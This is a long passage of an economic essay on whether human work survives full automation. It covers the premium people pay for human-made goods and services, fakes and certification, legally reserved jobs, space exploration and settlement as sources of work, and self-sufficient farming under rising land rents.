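Imas and Madarasz (2023), in *Superiority Seeking and the Preference for Exclusion*, tested whether people value something more when others can't have it. In the first experiment, 118 people in small groups could buy a custom T-shirt. Each wrote down the most they would pay, the experimenter drew a price at random, and everyone who had offered more bought a shirt at that price, so nobody could gain by giving a false figure. In some sessions, the experimenter first rolled a die to choose one to three people who would not be allowed to buy. The median offer for the same shirt was $5 in those sessions and $2.50 in the others.

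In the second experiment, 274 people took part in sessions that each auctioned a single shirt. Randomly excluding some people from the bidding raised the average bid by 78 cents, even though less competition should have lowered it. That is a large effect compared with the average bid of $1.41 across the whole experiment. The effect was much weaker when the researchers excluded the people who had said they wanted the shirt least. This fits the theory, since the remaining bidders had no reason to think that anyone excluded wanted it more.

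These experiments support Girard's idea, but they don't test for a human premium, because the buyers weren't paying for who made the shirt. A villa on a private beach could satisfy the same wish without giving anyone a job.

Imas and Graelin Mandel asked people to bid real money for art prints, which were described as made by either a person or AI, and as either the only copy or one of many. Exclusivity added 44 per cent to the value of the human-made prints and 21 per cent to that of the AI-made ones. Imas thinks people see anything made by AI as easy to reproduce, whatever the seller says about the number of copies. But he told Patel that the price of AI prints was the same whether there was one copy or 500. The size of the effect is therefore uncertain, but in both accounts exclusivity added more to the value of the human-made prints.

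Many other studies keep a work the same and change only what people believe about its maker. *Beauty Is Human* (2026) reviews them and reports that people like a painting less, and rate it as less beautiful, profound and valuable, when its label says AI made it. This happens even among people who say they can't tell the human and AI works apart. Researchers have found similar effects with music and news headlines. In *Struggle Premium* (2026), 72.9 per cent of the people surveyed said they would pay more for human-made creative work, though they didn't have to spend any money to say so.

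The premium may also depend on comparison. In experiments that Columbia Business School describes, people valued art labelled as human-made more highly when they saw it beside art labelled as AI-made, but not when nobody mentioned AI. This could help human artists under full automation, when buyers would see machine-made work everywhere.

The evidence from real markets is mixed. Goldberg and Lam (2025), in *Generative AI in Equilibrium*, studied an online image marketplace before and after it began accepting labeled AI images. Goldberg told Stanford Graduate School of Business that the results suggest AI images are substitutes for human ones. Someone buying a picture for a leaflet probably cares more about the picture than about who made it. Imas's own example is the coffee chain Starbucks, which automated more of its work, decided this was a mistake, and began hiring more baristas per shop.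 Its chief executive said customers stayed longer because of handwritten notes on cups, ceramic cups and better seats. Ceramic cups and seats don't need a barista, so it is hard to tell how much of the change came from human contact.

### If machines become much better

All these experiments compare human work with machine work of similar quality. Under full automation the machine's service might be far better, and the premium would have to outweigh the difference.

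If Restrepo is right that enough compute would make up for the missing human touch in therapy, the price of AI therapy limits what human therapists can charge. If a patient thinks ten hours with an AI therapist are worth one hour with a person, and an AI-hour costs £3, the patient will pay a human therapist at most £30 an hour. If the AI-hour falls to 30p, that maximum falls to £3. Human therapists can avoid this limit only if some patients would refuse a machine however good and cheap it became. Susskind doubts that many people have such preferences. For instance, he doesn't expect patients always to insist on a human doctor, however good AI becomes at diagnosis.

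Sentio's *AI and the Future of Therapy Careers*, a guide for therapy students, reports that tens of millions of Americans already use general chatbots for mental health support. It says that AI outperforms the average therapist in several ways, but not in work that depends on the therapist being a person. An essay in Time says that AI therapists are cheaper, work at any hour and make people less afraid of being judged. But it argues that awkward moments with a human therapist, such as when the therapist sets a boundary, are a useful part of treatment.

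If those awkward moments help because of their effect on the patient, a better machine could provide them too. Patients who want another person to know and understand them have a more lasting reason to see a human. Nobody knows how many patients want this. Counting chatbot users doesn't answer the question, because many of them may be unable to afford a therapist.

Trammell argues in Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026) that people might turn down human services even if they were free, because using them takes time. A simplified version of his formula is

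satisfaction = (1 − L) × M + L

where L is the share of their time that people spend on things other people provide, and M is how enjoyable the rest of their time is with the best machines. Time spent on human services always counts as 1. If M is 0.5, people do best to spend all their time on human services. If M is 3, they do best to spend none. Real people like variety and wouldn't switch so completely, but the formula shows why price isn't the only obstacle. Trammell points out that some passengers already prefer a driverless taxi and wouldn't take a ride with a human driver even if it cost nothing. Likewise, a meal by a human chef uses up appetite that a diner could have saved for a better one.

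Tastes may change. Susskind imagines listeners who prize a piece of music because an AI made it, drawing on more human experience than any one composer could have. Imas suggested to Patel that evolution might instead strengthen the desire for human company, because people who have it are more likely to find a partner and have children. Even if he is right, evolution would take too many generations to help workers whose wages fall within a few decades.

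### Fakes

The premium for human work depends on what the buyer believes, so sellers have a reason to lie. *Beauty Is Human* found that when people love a piece of AI-generated art, they think a human made it. Someone who sells AI art as human work could therefore collect the premium without employing an artist.

Fakes could also drive out honest makers. Suppose buyers will pay £30 for a mug they know is handmade and £5 for a machine-made one, and a potter needs £20 a mug to stay in business. If buyers can't tell the mugs apart and think half of those labelled "handmade" are fakes, they will pay about £17.50. Potters give up, the share of fakes rises, and the price falls towards £5. People would still want handmade mugs but would have no reliable way to buy one.

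A trusted certificate costing £4 a mug would keep the potter in business, because certified mugs could sell for £30. Imas expects certifying where things come from to be one of the new jobs. Customers can also see for themselves that a person is doing the work, as they do at a barber's or a concert. Pictures, recorded music and text sold online are much easier to fake. A therapist in the same room is harder to fake than one on a screen, at least until robots can pass for people.

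### Who could earn a living

Imas says the objection he hears most often is that not everyone is creative. He replies that people in the relational sector don't need to be Picasso, because customers only need to feel that somebody made the product for them. He adds that education, care, hospitality and similar services already employ nearly 50 million people in the US. But that figure includes everyone who works in those services now, when machines can't do most of the tasks, so it doesn't show how many workers would be kept because customers would pay extra for them.

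He told Patel that a doctor's job would be relational if patients would pay more to hear a diagnosis from a person, even if machines did everything else. But suppose doctors now spend a quarter of their time talking to patients. Once machines do the rest, a quarter as many doctors could hold the same number of conversations. All of today's doctors would keep their jobs only if patients wanted four times as much conversation with them.

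The reason for preferring a person affects how many people can earn money from that preference. Millions can watch the same chess champion, so a preference for human achievement may support a few famous players and leave little for everyone else. A nurse can sit with only one patient at a time, so a preference for empathy creates many more jobs. According to Forethought, the arts, entertainment and recreation account for 1.1 per cent of US GDP, and wages in those industries for less than 0.6 per cent.

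A commenter on Understanding AI, a newsletter, argues that even if most people were happy with machines, a sizeable minority who preferred human waiters, doctors and teachers would provide enough jobs. That requires the minority to spend far more than it does now. If one diner in five wants a human waiter and nobody eats out more often, four waiters in five lose their jobs. Some of them, along with former office workers, would try to become carers or barbers. The barber could charge £17 only while customers were plentiful, and the influx of new barbers might push the price well below that.

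The customers also need money. Patel objected to Imas that human workers would buy things from the machine economy, while machines would buy nothing from human baristas, so money would keep leaking out of the human economy. Suppose human workers spend half their income on machine-made goods and half on each other's services. If the people who own the machines spend £1 million a year on human services, workers earn that million, then the half million they spend on each other, then a quarter of a million, and so on, for a total of £2 million. In general,

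W = S/m

where W is the workers' total income, S is what the machines' owners spend on human services, and m is the share of workers' income that goes on machine-made goods. If S is zero, the workers end up with nothing, however much they like each other's cooking. Dividends or benefits paid to everyone would also bring money in. The relational sector therefore can't replace the transfers and shared ownership that people without capital would need, because it depends on somebody having money to spend on it.

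Imas says his argument works best in rich countries. He is more worried about poorer countries whose economies grew by making goods for rich ones, because rich countries could use machines to make those goods themselves.

Jobs that depend on personal relationships may also have a social cost. In *After Work, We'll Have Each Other*, Collier argues that impersonal jobs let people earn respect for what they do, whereas in societies built on relationships, respect depends on belonging to the right group. Much of her evidence comes from the court of Louis XIV, where the duc de Saint-Simon spent years in disputes over rank, and from a working-class Italian American district of Boston in the 1950s. The sociologist Herbert Gans lived in that district and found a warm community that judged people by their loyalty to the group and mocked boys who did well at school. But people in both places depended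 on family or patrons for their standing. A nurse whom strangers choose and pay is closer to the impersonal labour market that Collier wants to keep.

### Trammell and Imas on the long run

Trammell accepts that a mild preference for human services could keep labour's share of income high. He shows this with a formula for a person's satisfaction:

U = 10 × (1 − e⁻ᴷ) + (1 − e⁻ᴸ)

Here K is the quantity of machine-made goods the person consumes, L is the quantity of human services, and e is about 2.72. Machine-made goods can provide up to 10 units of satisfaction and human services only up to 1. But each extra machine-made good adds less than the one before, and the supply of human services stays fixed because the number of people is fixed.

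The price of each thing depends on how much satisfaction one more unit would add. With L held at 1, people spend about 9 per cent of their money on human services, such as concerts and care, when K is 1, about 52 per cent when K is 5, and about 99 per cent when K is 10. By then they have so many machine-made goods that one more is worth almost nothing to them.

But Trammell doesn't expect this to happen, because the formula assumes that machines keep making the same kinds of goods. In practice people invent new ones, which raises the 10. He imagines an economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 predicting that people would one day have all the horses, cheese and yurts they wanted and would spend the rest of their money on singers. After a thousand years of growth, people still spend only a tiny share of their money on singers, largely because they can now buy cars and phones. Trammell expects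 advanced AI to invent new goods even faster.

Rich people may not spend much of their money on human services. Some would rather own more companies, and those who save the most end up with most of the wealth. Patel gave the example of Mark Zuckerberg, who hires dancers for his wife's birthday but keeps most of his wealth in Meta shares. Imas replied that if capital became very plentiful, the return on it would fall and the rich would have less reason to save. He added that the great industrialists of the past eventually bought things and built libraries. But he conceded that he had no answer if the few who kept saving came to own nearly everything.

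Trammell and Imas are partly answering different questions. Imas expects spending and jobs to move into the relational sector in rich countries as machine-made goods become cheap. He accepts that labour's share of national income may fall but expects it to remain substantial. Trammell thinks the share will probably approach zero in the long run, and that demand for human services will only slow the fall. Imas replies that machine-made goods replaced craft in the past because most households were too poor to pay for both, and that richer households may choose differently.

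In a comment under Imas's essay, Trammell objected to using the habits of today's rich as a guide. The rich have spent more than the poor on human performers since the Middle Ages, and people today are hundreds of times richer than people then, yet the share they spend on performers is close to zero. An American on $40,000 a year doesn't spend money the way a medieval lord with the same buying power did, because there are so many new things to buy. Imas and Trammell both cite the economist Joachim Hubmer, who found that richer American households spend a larger share of their money on things that take a lot of human labour. But his data also show labour's share of income falling as the whole country grew richer.

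Trammell's argument is stronger about the long run, because past growth created new goods quickly enough to keep performers' share of spending small. But a small share doesn't have to mean low pay, as Restrepo showed with his model. Pay in the relational sector would also depend on how evenly workers shared the money, since a few famous performers might take most of it.

Imas told Patel that researchers could measure the human premium by asking what people would pay for a service when a person does one of the tasks and what they would pay for the same service when no person is involved. This would cover only services that exist now, because customers can't yet compare a nurse with machines that haven't been built.

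### Work that people think a person ought to do

Some work might stay with people because they think it would be wrong to hand it to machines, whatever customers prefer. Susskind treats this moral objection as a separate limit on automation. Many people believe that a human should decide whether to fire a weapon, send someone to prison or end a patient's treatment.

Some people want human judgment because they think a machine can imitate moral judgment but can't exercise it. Others want somebody they can hold responsible. The philosopher John Tasioulas argues that there is solidarity between a judge and a defendant because both are rational beings. He also says that people need to be able to understand the reasons for decisions about them.

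Some of these duties would weaken as machines improved. If the reason for keeping human judges is that they make fewer mistakes, it disappears once machines make fewer. The wish for reasons people can understand may also stop being a reason to keep humans. A doctor who has to keep explaining a diagnosis will eventually fall back on instinct or experience, and an AI might one day explain its decisions better. Other duties don't depend on results. Someone who thinks only a human has the right to take away a person's liberty will think so however accurate the machine is.

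Holding to that view could lead to worse results. Suppose human judges wrongly convict four of every 100 innocent defendants, while a machine wrongly convicts one. In a country that tries 10,000 innocent people, keeping human judges means 300 more wrongful convictions. Susskind thinks a duty independent of results could still hold however much machines improve, but he expects cases like this to make people wonder whether they care about results after all.

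Trammell told Patel that he thinks human-only judging and law-making are transitional. Forms of government have changed many times, and he expects AI-run political systems to out-compete the others once they are much more efficient. That could happen even if handing government to machines were wrong. His prediction is most plausible for military command, where an army that waits for a general to approve every strike may lose to one that doesn't. Courts face less pressure, because a country can usually let a trial take months without much harm.

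Laws can also reserve work for people without any deep moral reason. Imas pointed out to Patel that clients often need a licensed lawyer to take responsibility for the result. Where the law forbids machines to do a job, the cost of machines no longer limits the wage. The worker's pay then depends on how many people have the licence and whether voters keep accepting the extra cost.

A job that the law reserves for people may shrink to approving a machine's decisions. Suppose ten judges each hear four cases a day. If an AI hears the cases and drafts the judgments, and a judge takes six minutes to read and sign each one, a single judge can get through all 40 in four hours. The judge is still doing paid work for others, but whether that work is judging depends on having the time and knowledge to notice a bad decision and the power to change it.

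How much human work the law protects therefore depends on why people want a human there. If they only want someone to hold responsible, one judge who signs 40 judgments a day may be enough, though it would be unfair to blame that judge for an error that nobody could have spotted in six minutes. If they want a person to listen to defendants and weigh what they say, the hearings will take about as long as they do now, and the court will still need about ten judges.

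## Space exploration as work for people

If people on Earth want too few human barbers, nurses and teachers to keep everyone employed, space might provide the missing jobs. In August 2025 Sam Altman, who heads OpenAI, told the journalist Cleo Abram that a student graduating in 2035 could well be leaving to explore the solar system in "some completely new, exciting, super well-paid, super interesting job". *Will the future of work for Gen Z include space?* (Fore, 2025) discusses this forecast alongside the plans of Elon Musk, who runs the rocket company SpaceX, and Jeff Bezos, who founded its competitor Blue Origin.

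Musk and Bezos say less about jobs than Altman does. Musk mainly wants humans to survive a disaster on Earth. In October 2025 Bezos predicted that millions of people would be living in space within a couple of decades, mostly because they wanted to. But he said that robots could do any work on the Moon much more cheaply than people (Royle, 2025, *Amazon founder Jeff Bezos says 'millions of people' will be living in space by 2045*).

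All three have money at stake. OpenAI sells AI that may take over graduates' first jobs, so the company benefits if people expect better jobs to follow. Bezos thinks Blue Origin will be the best business he has been involved in. Gioino (2026), in *Elon Musk will get a billion shares of SpaceX*, reports that Musk will receive those shares if the company's market value reaches a series of targets, up to $7.5 trillion, and at least a million people live permanently on Mars. The shares were worth $165 billion in June 2026.

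SpaceX was more cautious in the documents it filed before selling shares to the public. Reuters' *SpaceX says unproven AI space data centers may not be commercially viable* (2026) reports the company's warning to investors that settlements on the Moon and Mars rely on unproven technologies and may never make commercial sense. American law requires companies to list such risks, and doing so protects them from lawsuits, so the warning isn't a prediction of failure.

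Space can replace the jobs that people lose on Earth only if there is plenty to do there and people are useful enough to justify the cost of sending them. Millions must be able to go, and someone must pay them. Ideally, they would also find the work meaningful.

### What a human worker costs in space

Space may well offer unlimited work, since it holds more metal and sunlight than people could ever use. But that work will go to people only if they are worth hiring. A company with a mine on the Moon could send more robots whenever it needed more labor.

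On Earth, people might still get work because machines are being used for something more valuable, as Noah Smith argues. That is much less likely in space, where keeping a person alive costs so much. NASA's inspector general estimated in 2018 that cargo companies charged $63,200 per kilogram delivered to the International Space Station under their first contracts. If a worker there needs 3 kilograms of supplies a day, even with air and water recycled, delivery costs $189,600 a day, or $23,700 for every hour of an eight-hour shift. If rockets became a hundred times cheaper, delivery would still cost $237 an hour, before any wage.

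A robot needs power and spare parts, but no food, air or flight home. A hotel cleaner could keep a job by charging less per shirt than a robot costs, but an astronaut might be too expensive even when working for nothing. Horses were replaced for the same reason, once their work was worth less than their keep. Settlers who grew their own food would need fewer deliveries, but someone would have to build the greenhouses first.

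*Space Development and Space Science Together, an Historic Opportunity* (2016) accepts that a robot may one day do as much science per hour as a person for far less money. It still argues for sending people to build mines and outposts, because development would go much faster with humans than with robots alone. This argument is plausible while robots get stuck on things people find easy. But it would fail once robots no longer needed human help, as the case for pairing human chess players with computers did.

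### Astronauts and robots as explorers

The best evidence that people are useful in space comes from the Apollo missions, which landed astronauts on the Moon six times between 1969 and 1972. *Dispelling the myth of robotic efficiency* (Crawford, 2012) compares them with robotic missions to the Moon and Mars.

| | Astronauts | Robots |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | 35.7 km in three days (Apollo 17) | 34.4 km in eight years (the Mars rover Opportunity) |
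| Rock and soil brought back | 382 kg from over 2,000 places | 0.32 kg from three places (three Soviet Luna missions) |
| Time on the surface | 12.5 days (all six Apollo landings) | 5,162 days (the Mars rovers Spirit and Opportunity, to the end of 2011) |
| Cost | $175 billion for six sites | $2.5 billion for one site (Mars Science Laboratory) |

Steve Squyres, who led the science for Spirit and Opportunity, wrote that a person could do in under a minute most of what a rover does on a perfect day. Crawford calculates this as a ratio of about 1,500 to 1. He also cites a field test at the Haughton crater in the Canadian Arctic, where researchers gave exploration tasks to a person in a spacesuit and to a rover controlled from California. They concluded that humans could be 10 to 100 times more productive per hour than future robots controlled from Earth.

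According to Crawford, Apollo led to over a thousand times more scientific papers per day on the surface than Spirit and Opportunity did. This figure overstates what the astronauts themselves contributed, because many of those papers came from laboratories on Earth, where scientists have had decades to study the samples. Crawford found that the most productive missions after Apollo were the robotic Luna landers, which also brought back soil. A robot that returned as much as Apollo did, 382 kilograms from 2,000 places, might therefore have led to a similar number of papers, though no robot of that time could have collected those samples.

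The Planetary Society's *Why send people back to the Moon?* reports that some experts think astronauts are up to 1,000 times more efficient than rovers and up to 100 times more expensive. If both figures are right, a dollar spent on astronauts buys ten times as much science. But robots would need to become only ten times more productive to match astronauts per dollar, even though an astronaut would still do 100 times as much work in a day. Once a robot can do as much in a day as a person, a dollar spent on astronauts buys a hundredth as much science as a dollar spent on robots.

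Crawford doesn't think that smarter robots would get cheaper. Planets are large and rough, so a rover the size of a matchbox would get stuck behind small rocks, however intelligent it was. He points out that the cost of robotic Mars missions had risen from $374 million for Pathfinder, which landed in 1997, to $2.5 billion for Mars Science Laboratory. That is a good argument against expecting tiny, cheap explorers, but a robot as large as an astronaut still wouldn't need air.

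Crawford also argues that adding science costs little on missions that governments would pay for anyway. The US sent people to the Moon to beat the Soviet Union, and adding science raised the cost of Apollo by only about $2.1 billion, less than the price of one modern Mars rover. If governments go on sending crews for political reasons, scientists should use the flights. Under full automation, though, a capable robot could travel on the same ship and do the science.

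Martin Rees, a former Astronomer Royal, and Donald Goldsmith, an astronomer and science writer, argue the opposite. They say robots already outperform astronauts at exploration, at far lower cost and without risking lives, and will keep improving while human bodies won't. They admit that 50 years ago nobody thought a machine could have noticed the strange orange soil that the geologist on Apollo 17 spotted, which probably came from an unsuspected volcanic eruption.

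Crawford had reported a NASA survey in which humans were ahead of robots on 13 of 18 skills. In *The End of Astronauts* (2022), Rees and Goldsmith expected that within 20 to 30 years people would be ahead on only a couple of these, cognition and decision-making. The Space Review criticized them for giving no evidence, and noted that AI had repeatedly taken longer than its supporters promised. The criticism about evidence was fair in 2022, but AI has since advanced very quickly. It has advanced most at reasoning and planning, where Rees and Goldsmith expected people to stay ahead longest, and less at physical work.

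Space shuttle crews repaired and upgraded the Hubble Space Telescope on five missions, but Beichman (2023) notes in *More machine than human?* that its successor, the James Webb Space Telescope, went into service without any help from astronauts. Beichman worked on the Webb telescope and is an old friend of Goldsmith's, but still thinks politics and human desire will keep people flying in space.

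### The Mars drives that an AI planned

A Mars rover is slow partly because its drivers are far away. Mars is on average 225 million kilometres from Earth, and a radio signal takes about 12 minutes to travel that distance, so nobody can steer a rover live. For 28 years human planners have studied images of the ground, chosen waypoints, usually no more than 100 metres apart, and sent the rover the route.

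NASA JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) describes a test in which the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which runs the rover, used Anthropic's Claude models to plan its route. The AI examined orbital images and slope data, identified hazards such as boulder fields and sand ripples, and drew a continuous path with waypoints. Engineers then ran the commands through a virtual copy of the rover and checked more than 500,000 variables before sending anything to Mars. Perseverance drove 210 metres on 8 December 2025 and 246 metres two days later.

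The AI took over one difficult task from the rover planners, while engineers still checked that the plan was safe. Two short drives aren't enough to show whether it plans better than people do. The AI ran on Earth, so the rover still had to wait for instructions. AI on the rover would be a larger change, because it could detect an odd patch of soil and turn towards it without instructions from Earth. Vandi Verma, a roboticist on the Perseverance team, expects AI to help rovers drive for kilometres at a time with less work for their operators, and to search through images for features scientists would want to see.

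### Who pays for people to go

Artemis II, the first crewed flight to the Moon since 1972, is the clearest recent example of what governments get for their money when they send people into space. Four astronauts left Earth on 1 April 2026 and flew around the Moon without landing. The trip took ten days, according to Cooper (2026). *Artemis, the Moon and the case for utopia* (O'Reilly, 2026) reports that they travelled 252,757 miles from Earth, farther than anyone before them.

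The flight mainly tested equipment for a landing that NASA plans for 2028. According to New Atlas' *Humans in space*, the Artemis programme had cost $93 billion by February 2026 and had flown only once, without a crew. The Planetary Society compares a similar figure with the price of about 30 Perseverance missions, although the money also paid for rockets and spacecraft that later crews will use.

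Artemis II was also dangerous, though the crew came home unharmed. On the earlier flight in 2022, pieces of the capsule's heat shield had broken away, and NASA's inspector general said the problem posed significant risks to the next crew. Some former astronauts wanted Artemis II to fly without a crew. In *What's keeping the Artemis astronauts safe?*, Stahl (2026) quotes Paul Sean Hill, a former NASA director of mission operations, who said that anyone who called the mission safe didn't understand the risks.

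Many people watched Artemis II because there were people on board, though 30 more rovers would probably have been a better purchase if the goal were scientific results. The Space Review's *Artemis 2, Project Hail Mary, and the risks and benefits of human spaceflight*, an essay by a biologist, argues that robots are more practical and cost less, but don't inspire the public or display national prestige as a crew can. This human premium is like the one that supports chess champions, except that taxpayers pay it. Both could survive full automation because people want to watch other people.

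But a premium for inspiration pays for very few people. Four astronauts were enough to draw a worldwide audience, and a crew of 400 wouldn't have been 100 times as inspiring.

Funding is also uncertain. In the month of the flight, the White House proposed cutting NASA's budget by 23 per cent to $18.8 billion, which would be its smallest since 1961 after inflation. The science budget would fall by 46 per cent, according to The Planetary Society's *The Space Advocate Newsletter, April 2026* (2026). A leading Republican senator rejected the plan, and Congress had turned down similar cuts the year before. Bill Gates would spend the money on Earth, and told the BBC in 2023 that going to Mars is expensive, while measles vaccines save a life for about $1,000.

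Private companies would need customers for whatever people do in space. Semafor's *SpaceX IPO filing lays out Musk's interplanetary manifesto* reports that Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet business, made an adjusted profit of $7.1 billion in 2025, compared with $6.6 billion for the whole company. Starlink's satellites carry no crew. City AM's *SpaceX IPO prospectus is notably vague on Musk's long-term ambitions* quotes the company's reasons for wanting a base on the Moon, the first of which is a huge expansion of computing capacity for AI. If the base sells computing capacity, its owners will want people there only if they help to produce it more cheaply than robots could.

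### How many people could go

O'Reilly notes that fewer than 800 people have ever been in space. The world's labour force has more than 3.5 billion people, so less than one person has been to space for every four million of today's workers. If a few dozen of the class of 2035 flew, Altman's forecast would come true for them, but the other graduates would still need work.

Even if half the million residents of Musk's colony had paid jobs, that would be only one job for every 7,000 workers on Earth. If each ship carried 100 people, settling the colony would take 10,000 flights. Earth and Mars are well placed for the journey about every 26 months, or nine times in 20 years, so more than 1,100 full ships would have to leave each time.

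The planned dates for the first flights to Mars keep moving. In 2025 Musk said that Starship, the rocket SpaceX is developing for the journey, would carry Tesla's humanoid Optimus robots there in late 2026. People might follow as soon as 2029, though he thought 2031 more likely, according to David, in *'Artificial super astronauts'*. By June 2026 SpaceX was aiming for uncrewed flights as early as 2028. The economist John Quiggin says that humans will never leave Earth in significant numbers. *No planet but this one* (Quiggin, 2018) argues that people in the 1970s expected rapid progress in space travel because flight had improved so quickly, and did not know that the fastest period was already over.

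Very capable AI could prove Quiggin wrong by designing better rockets and robots, but it couldn't as easily speed up research into what Mars does to people. Only 12 people, the Apollo moonwalkers, have spent more than about 30 seconds at a time in partial gravity, and the longest stay was about three days. Finding out whether a child can grow up healthy in Mars's gravity, a little over a third of Earth's, might take roughly a whole childhood. Mars also has no magnetic field to shield its residents from radiation. In January 2026 a "serious" medical problem cut short a crew's stay on the International Space Station, the first such evacuation in the station's history, according to QOSHE's *The Future of the Astronaut and Its Impact on Our Psychology* (2026). A crew on Mars couldn't get home as quickly.

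### The people who stay on Earth

Most jobs in space exploration are on Earth. For every astronaut, many people design spacecraft, plan missions, watch the controls and study the results. A larger space programme could therefore employ many people who never go to space.

But full automation would affect these jobs as much as other office and factory work. PYMNTS's *AI Takes on Mission Control as Artemis II Heads for the Moon* contrasts the six men who tracked Apollo 17 by hand, checking their calculations on paper, with Artemis II, where AI handled much of that work. The Mars drives automated part of another ground job. If machines could also design the rocket and analyse the samples, the cost of the machines would limit the pay for those tasks too.

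Some work would also remain because people want humans to do it. Voters may want a person to decide whether a crew should launch with a damaged heat shield, and astronauts may want a human voice on the radio. Scientists could go on studying Mars, perhaps without a salary, because they want to understand it themselves, even if an AI had already answered their questions.

### Settlement and adventure

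Rees wants robots to do the exploring, but he doesn't object to everyone who wants to leave Earth. In Times Higher Education's *Stars in our eyes obscure the view*, he says of sending people into space that "as a scientist I'm against it, but as a human being I'm in favour". The two views concern different purposes. Someone who wants to know what lies under the Martian ice needs a good sample, whether a person or a robot drilled it, but someone who wants to stand on Mars has to go there. A settlement also needs people, because robots alone wouldn't make a settlement.

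So settlement and adventure would still involve people under full automation, but neither automatically gives them a job. Adventurers are usually customers, as on the space tourism flights Blue Origin is best known for. A human pilot might have a job, but only if passengers would pay extra for one. A settlement needs settlers only as a village needs residents, and nobody pays villagers for living there. Musk's reward in shares works out at $165,000 for each of the million colonists, but it goes to him rather than to them.

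Robots would probably do most of the building as well. SpaceX may include Optimus robots in its first cargo for Mars, and the Atlantic Council, a think tank, wants NASA to use machines to prepare landing sites, build shelters and stock them before crews arrive. This is sensible because it protects the crews, but if it goes well, settlers will arrive at a finished town, and machines will already have done the pioneers' work of making the place fit to live in.

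In the book *Lunacy*, the philosopher Ben Bramble opposes settling space for now. Foust (2026), in a review also titled *Lunacy*, quotes Bramble's proposal that new space activities should for some time be purely scientific, with governments working together. Foust calls this as unrealistic as a city of a million people on Mars in 25 years, and says it would probably rule out communication and navigation satellites. Insights' *Before We Colonise Mars, Let's Fix Earth* is more sympathetic, and reports Bramble's argument that settlers would take human problems with them, including the desire to dominate others.

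Domination would be a particular danger in a place where somebody controls the air. On Earth, people who are unhappy with a company that runs everything for them can at least leave without losing their air supply. On Mars they would depend at every moment on the machines that make oxygen and maintain the pressure, and on whoever controls those machines. If the machines also did the cooking, cleaning and repairs, the residents would live much like the passengers on the spaceship in *WALL-E*, but with less chance of leaving.

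People who hope for a more active life in space can point out that Mars is too far away for help to arrive quickly, so settlers would have to rely on themselves. AI weakens that argument, because settlers who used it to depend less on Earth would depend more on the AI. The Planetary Society expects AI to support human crews, not replace them, and suggests that AI on board could let them depend less on Earth.

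Settlers could still have some work that others needed. Suppose the machines that supply air to a town of 1,000 people fail completely once in 50 years, and everyone dies unless trained residents can run the plant by hand. Those residents save an average of 20 lives a year, even though in most years they only practise. A second machine could provide the same protection, but if it runs the same software as the first, both may fail for the same reason. People would be less likely to fail at the same time.

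That would make the training worth paying for and give residents good reason to take it seriously, but it wouldn't occupy many of them. If 50 people could run the plant in an emergency, the other 950 would have to find something else to do, with fewer choices than they had on Earth.

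## Growing food and making things for oneself

People nobody will hire could still work for themselves. Rogelberg (2026) reports in *Elon Musk says that in 10 to 20 years, work will be optional* that Musk made this forecast at an investment forum in Washington in November 2025. Musk compared having a job to growing your own vegetables instead of buying them. Growing them is much harder, he said, but some people do it anyway "because they like growing vegetables".

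People grow food for at least three reasons. Some would go hungry otherwise, some do it for pleasure and can stop at any time, and some do it as part of a community's shared way of life. The Amish, for example, are Christian communities that limit their use of modern technology, and an Amish farmer may plough with horses because the church has agreed to do without tractors. That farmer could buy food, and could plough faster with a tractor, but using one would mean breaking with the neighbours.

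The gardeners Musk describes grow food for pleasure, since they have the money to buy it. In 2024 Musk suggested that a "universal high income" would provide that money, without explaining how. Samuel Solomon, a labour economist at Temple University, told Rogelberg that finding the political will to pay people who don't work is a separate problem from building the machines. The economist Ioana Marinescu also expects full automation, but later than Musk does, because robots are still expensive and specialised. If she is right, people who grow food and make things by hand will be able to compete with machines for longer than office workers will.

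### Leaving the machine economy alone

People without an income might have to grow their own food. Optimists see this as a safety net. They think people who can't find work in an automated economy could farm, build and sew for themselves, trade with others in the same position, and live about as well as people did before full automation.

Restrepo gives the most careful version of this argument. He imagines a no-AGI zone, where people would produce everything as they did before. His proof that average wages wouldn't fall fails if the zone has to compete with machines for land or energy. But he adds that the total of wages, rents and other income from scarce resources would still rise, even excluding income from compute, and that people own the land as well as their labour.

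The zone is more useful as a step in a proof than it would be as a refuge. If Restrepo's assumptions hold, the average worker earns at least as much outside the zone and has no reason to enter it. The people who would want to enter are those whose pay has fallen, and they couldn't bring everyone else with them. For example, the 50 surgeons and 50 cleaners together produced £5,750 an hour before AGI. Afterwards, each surgeon earned £60 an hour and each cleaner £70. Surgeons who wanted their old lives back would need cleaners in the zone, and the cleaners would now want £70 an hour. That would take £3,500 of the £5,750 and leave each surgeon with £45, less than they earn outside.

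The zone also has to be a small copy of the whole economy. One per cent of American workers is well over a million people, enough to include doctors, toolmakers and chemists. A village of 200 can't make its own antibiotics or ball bearings, so it would have to do without them or sell something to outsiders to pay for them.

### When land becomes expensive

Even people who want to produce everything themselves need somewhere to do it. The average acre of American cropland cost $6,020 in 2026 and rented for $160 a year, according to Farm Policy News' *US Cropland Tops $6,000 per Acre for First Time in 2026* (2026). Suppose a household rents five acres, grows all its own food and sells the surplus for $4,000 a year. It spends $2,000 on things it can't make, such as tools, cloth and medicine. The highest rent per acre it can afford is

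r = (S − B)/N

where S is what it earns from sales, B is what it spends on outside goods and N is the number of acres. Here r is $400. At today's rent the household pays $800 a year and has $1,200 left over.

The owners of machines might also want the land. *Farmer turns down $15.7 million offer from data center developers* (Ma, 2026) describes developers offering a Pennsylvania farmer $60,000 an acre, about ten times the national average for cropland. If rents rose in proportion, the household would owe about $1,600 an acre, or $8,000 a year, and could pay only $2,000. It would lose the land even though it farmed as well as ever and had never competed with a machine for a job.

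Cheap machine-made goods could have the same effect without any rise in rent. If machines cut the price of everything the household sells and buys by three-quarters, it earns $1,000 from sales and spends $500 on purchases. The highest rent it can afford falls to $100 an acre, which is less than the current rent.

Nothing like this has happened across the US. Average cropland prices have risen by 21.8 per cent since 2022, and average rents fell by $1 an acre in 2026. But the Farm Bureau (2026), a farmers' organisation, says that development, energy projects and outside investment increasingly affect the price of farmland, alongside what farmers can earn from it. Demand from outside farming would affect prices much more if AIs eventually outbid people for land, as Barnett forecasts.

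A household that owns its five acres is in a different position. At $60,000 an acre the land is worth $300,000, and if the household sold it and earned 5 per cent on the money, it would have $15,000 a year to live on instead of growing food. Restrepo's point that people own the land is true of people as a group, but rising rents enrich owners and force tenants out. Owners who want to stay may also struggle. Unless the tax office values the land as farmland, a property tax of 1 per cent would rise from about $300 a year to $3,000, which is more than the household can spare.

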